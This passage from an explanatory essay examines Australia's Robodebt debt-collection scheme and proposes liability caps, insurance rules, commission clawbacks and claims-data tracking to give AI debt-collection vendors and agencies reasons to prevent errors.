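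Insurance could also encourage firms to prevent errors. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI website, argues against simply excluding AI risks. An insurer could make firms pay the first part of every claim, or charge less to those that measure how many planted errors their reviewers catch. But to set fair discounts, insurers need to know which controls reduce claims, and they still have little experience with AI agents.

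### Robodebt

The best-documented mass error in automated debt collection happened in Australia, where the government was the creditor and also built the system. From July 2015 to November 2019, it used its Robodebt scheme to look for people who had been overpaid social security.

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods. The scheme divided the recorded income evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. The scheme treated her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 each time she claimed.

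She then had to prove the system wrong. If she did not explain the difference, the government decided she owed a debt. *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* (O'Brien and Chen, 2024) notes that the benefits agency asked people for evidence of earnings from many years before, although it had told them to keep such records for only six months. The paper also reports that pilot tests had found errors in 95% of cases, most of which overstated the debt.

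According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Tribunals had repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt, and the government had received advice that the practice was unlawful. The court noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

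Private collectors pursued some of the money. O'Brien and Chen report that three firms received about A$11.6 million and earned more the more they recovered. The royal commission that investigated the scheme found that paying the firms this way conflicted with their customer service duties. According to The Canberra Times, one of the firms, Probe Group, told a Senate inquiry that it received a percentage of the debts it recovered and no base rate, while the tax office paid it a flat rate for similar work. The inquiry also heard that some collectors made repeated threatening calls and threatened to seize property they had no power to seize. Commission alone can't explain such conduct, but it gave the firms no reason to check whether a debt was real.

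In May 2020 the government promised to refund the debts, and it eventually repaid about A$746 million. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, including legal costs. The judge in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) saw little evidence at the time that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a massive "stuff-up".

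The royal commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The claimants used them to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to it. In June 2026 the court approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. The total is nearly five times what was available before the records came out, which is a good reason for an agency to insist that its vendor keep logs.

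About 125,000 people have registered to share the compensation, and the total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The government had expected the package of measures containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Some claimants will receive a fixed A$1,000 or A$1,750, while others can seek more by proving their losses. The last payments are due in July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

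Taxpayers bore the financial cost, and few officials suffered formal penalties. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code of conduct 97 times. It recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the four still in the public service. The two most senior officials, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, had each headed the department that ran the scheme. The Commission could not sanction them because they had left. They must still disclose the findings if asked when seeking public service work in the next five years.

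Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department's officials in 2015 while the proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either for prosecution, because important admissions they had made could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

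Robodebt shows how long people can wait for their money when those in charge have reasons to defend the system. It used simple arithmetic, not a language model, so it is not evidence of how often AI agents make mistakes. It was also run by a government, which can keep paying compensation long after a private agency would have gone bankrupt.

### Giving each company a reason to prevent errors

In the invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance each year that an update disables the number check, and that the vendor could prevent this by spending $100,000 a year on extra testing. The expected loss is 5% of $5 million, or $250,000 a year, so the testing is worth paying for. But the vendor's cap limits its own expected loss to 5% of $300,000, or $15,000 a year. The cap would have to be at least $2 million for the testing to cover its cost to the vendor.

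A low cap is less of a problem when a vendor has many clients and the same fault affects many of them. If a fault hit ten agencies with the same losses and caps, the vendor would owe $3 million in total and would have reason to test.

The agency should therefore pay customers in full, then recover from the vendor any loss caused by a fault that only the vendor could have prevented. The cap on the vendor's liability should depend on how many people the agent contacts, and the vendor should carry enough insurance to cover it. The agency should bear losses caused by errors in its own account data, calling schedule and offer limits. Splitting every loss equally would be simpler, but each company would then save only half of any loss it prevented.

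A higher cap would make the agent more expensive, and some small agencies could not afford it. The added expense would cover a risk that debtors and strangers now bear without compensation. If proper cover makes the agent more expensive than human callers, its apparent savings came partly from leaving those people uncompensated.

The possibility of bankruptcy also weakens a collection agency's incentive to prevent errors. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986 that a company has too little reason to prevent a loss larger than its assets, because it can't lose more than it has. An agency worth $2 million loses about as much from a $15 million error as from a $5 million one. Many US states require collection agencies to post a bond, but usually for far less than a mass error could cost. A regulator could require agencies to carry more insurance if their AI agents make more calls,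 and to pay enough of each claim themselves that they still have a reason to be careful.

A vendor that earns a share of recoveries should return its share of any payment the agency refunds. The agency could hold back part of the commission for six months, since many errors take time to emerge. The vendor would then not profit from collecting money that people don't owe, but it could still profit from pressing people to pay debts they can't afford, so a flat fee is safer for those customers.

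Firms should also refund customers without waiting for them to claim. After Robodebt, the government refunded about 381,000 people, but only about 125,000 registered for the new compensation, which required them to come forward. The two groups were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but an agency that refunds only those who complain will probably keep much of what it wrongly collected.

Claims data could test whether these arrangements reduce errors. For each incident, insurers or regulators would need to record:

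- how many people the agent contacted, how many it harmed, and how much they lost;
- whether the cause was the account data, the firm's rules, the model or the calling software;
- what the agency, vendor and insurer each paid, and what customers never recovered;
- the vendor's cap, how it earned its fee, and how long the fault lasted.

Following the same vendors as their contracts change would be better than comparing vendors with high and low caps, which would mislead because careful vendors can afford to offer higher caps. The new insurance exclusions offer another test, because firms will lose cover at different times as their policies come up for renewal. If firms that lose cover start making fewer errors per 100,000 calls than similar firms that still have it, bearing the loss has probably made them more careful.

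Researchers would have to count errors in random samples of calls as well as in claims. A firm that loses its insurance might settle complaints quietly or make them harder to file, which would reduce its claims without making its customers better off.
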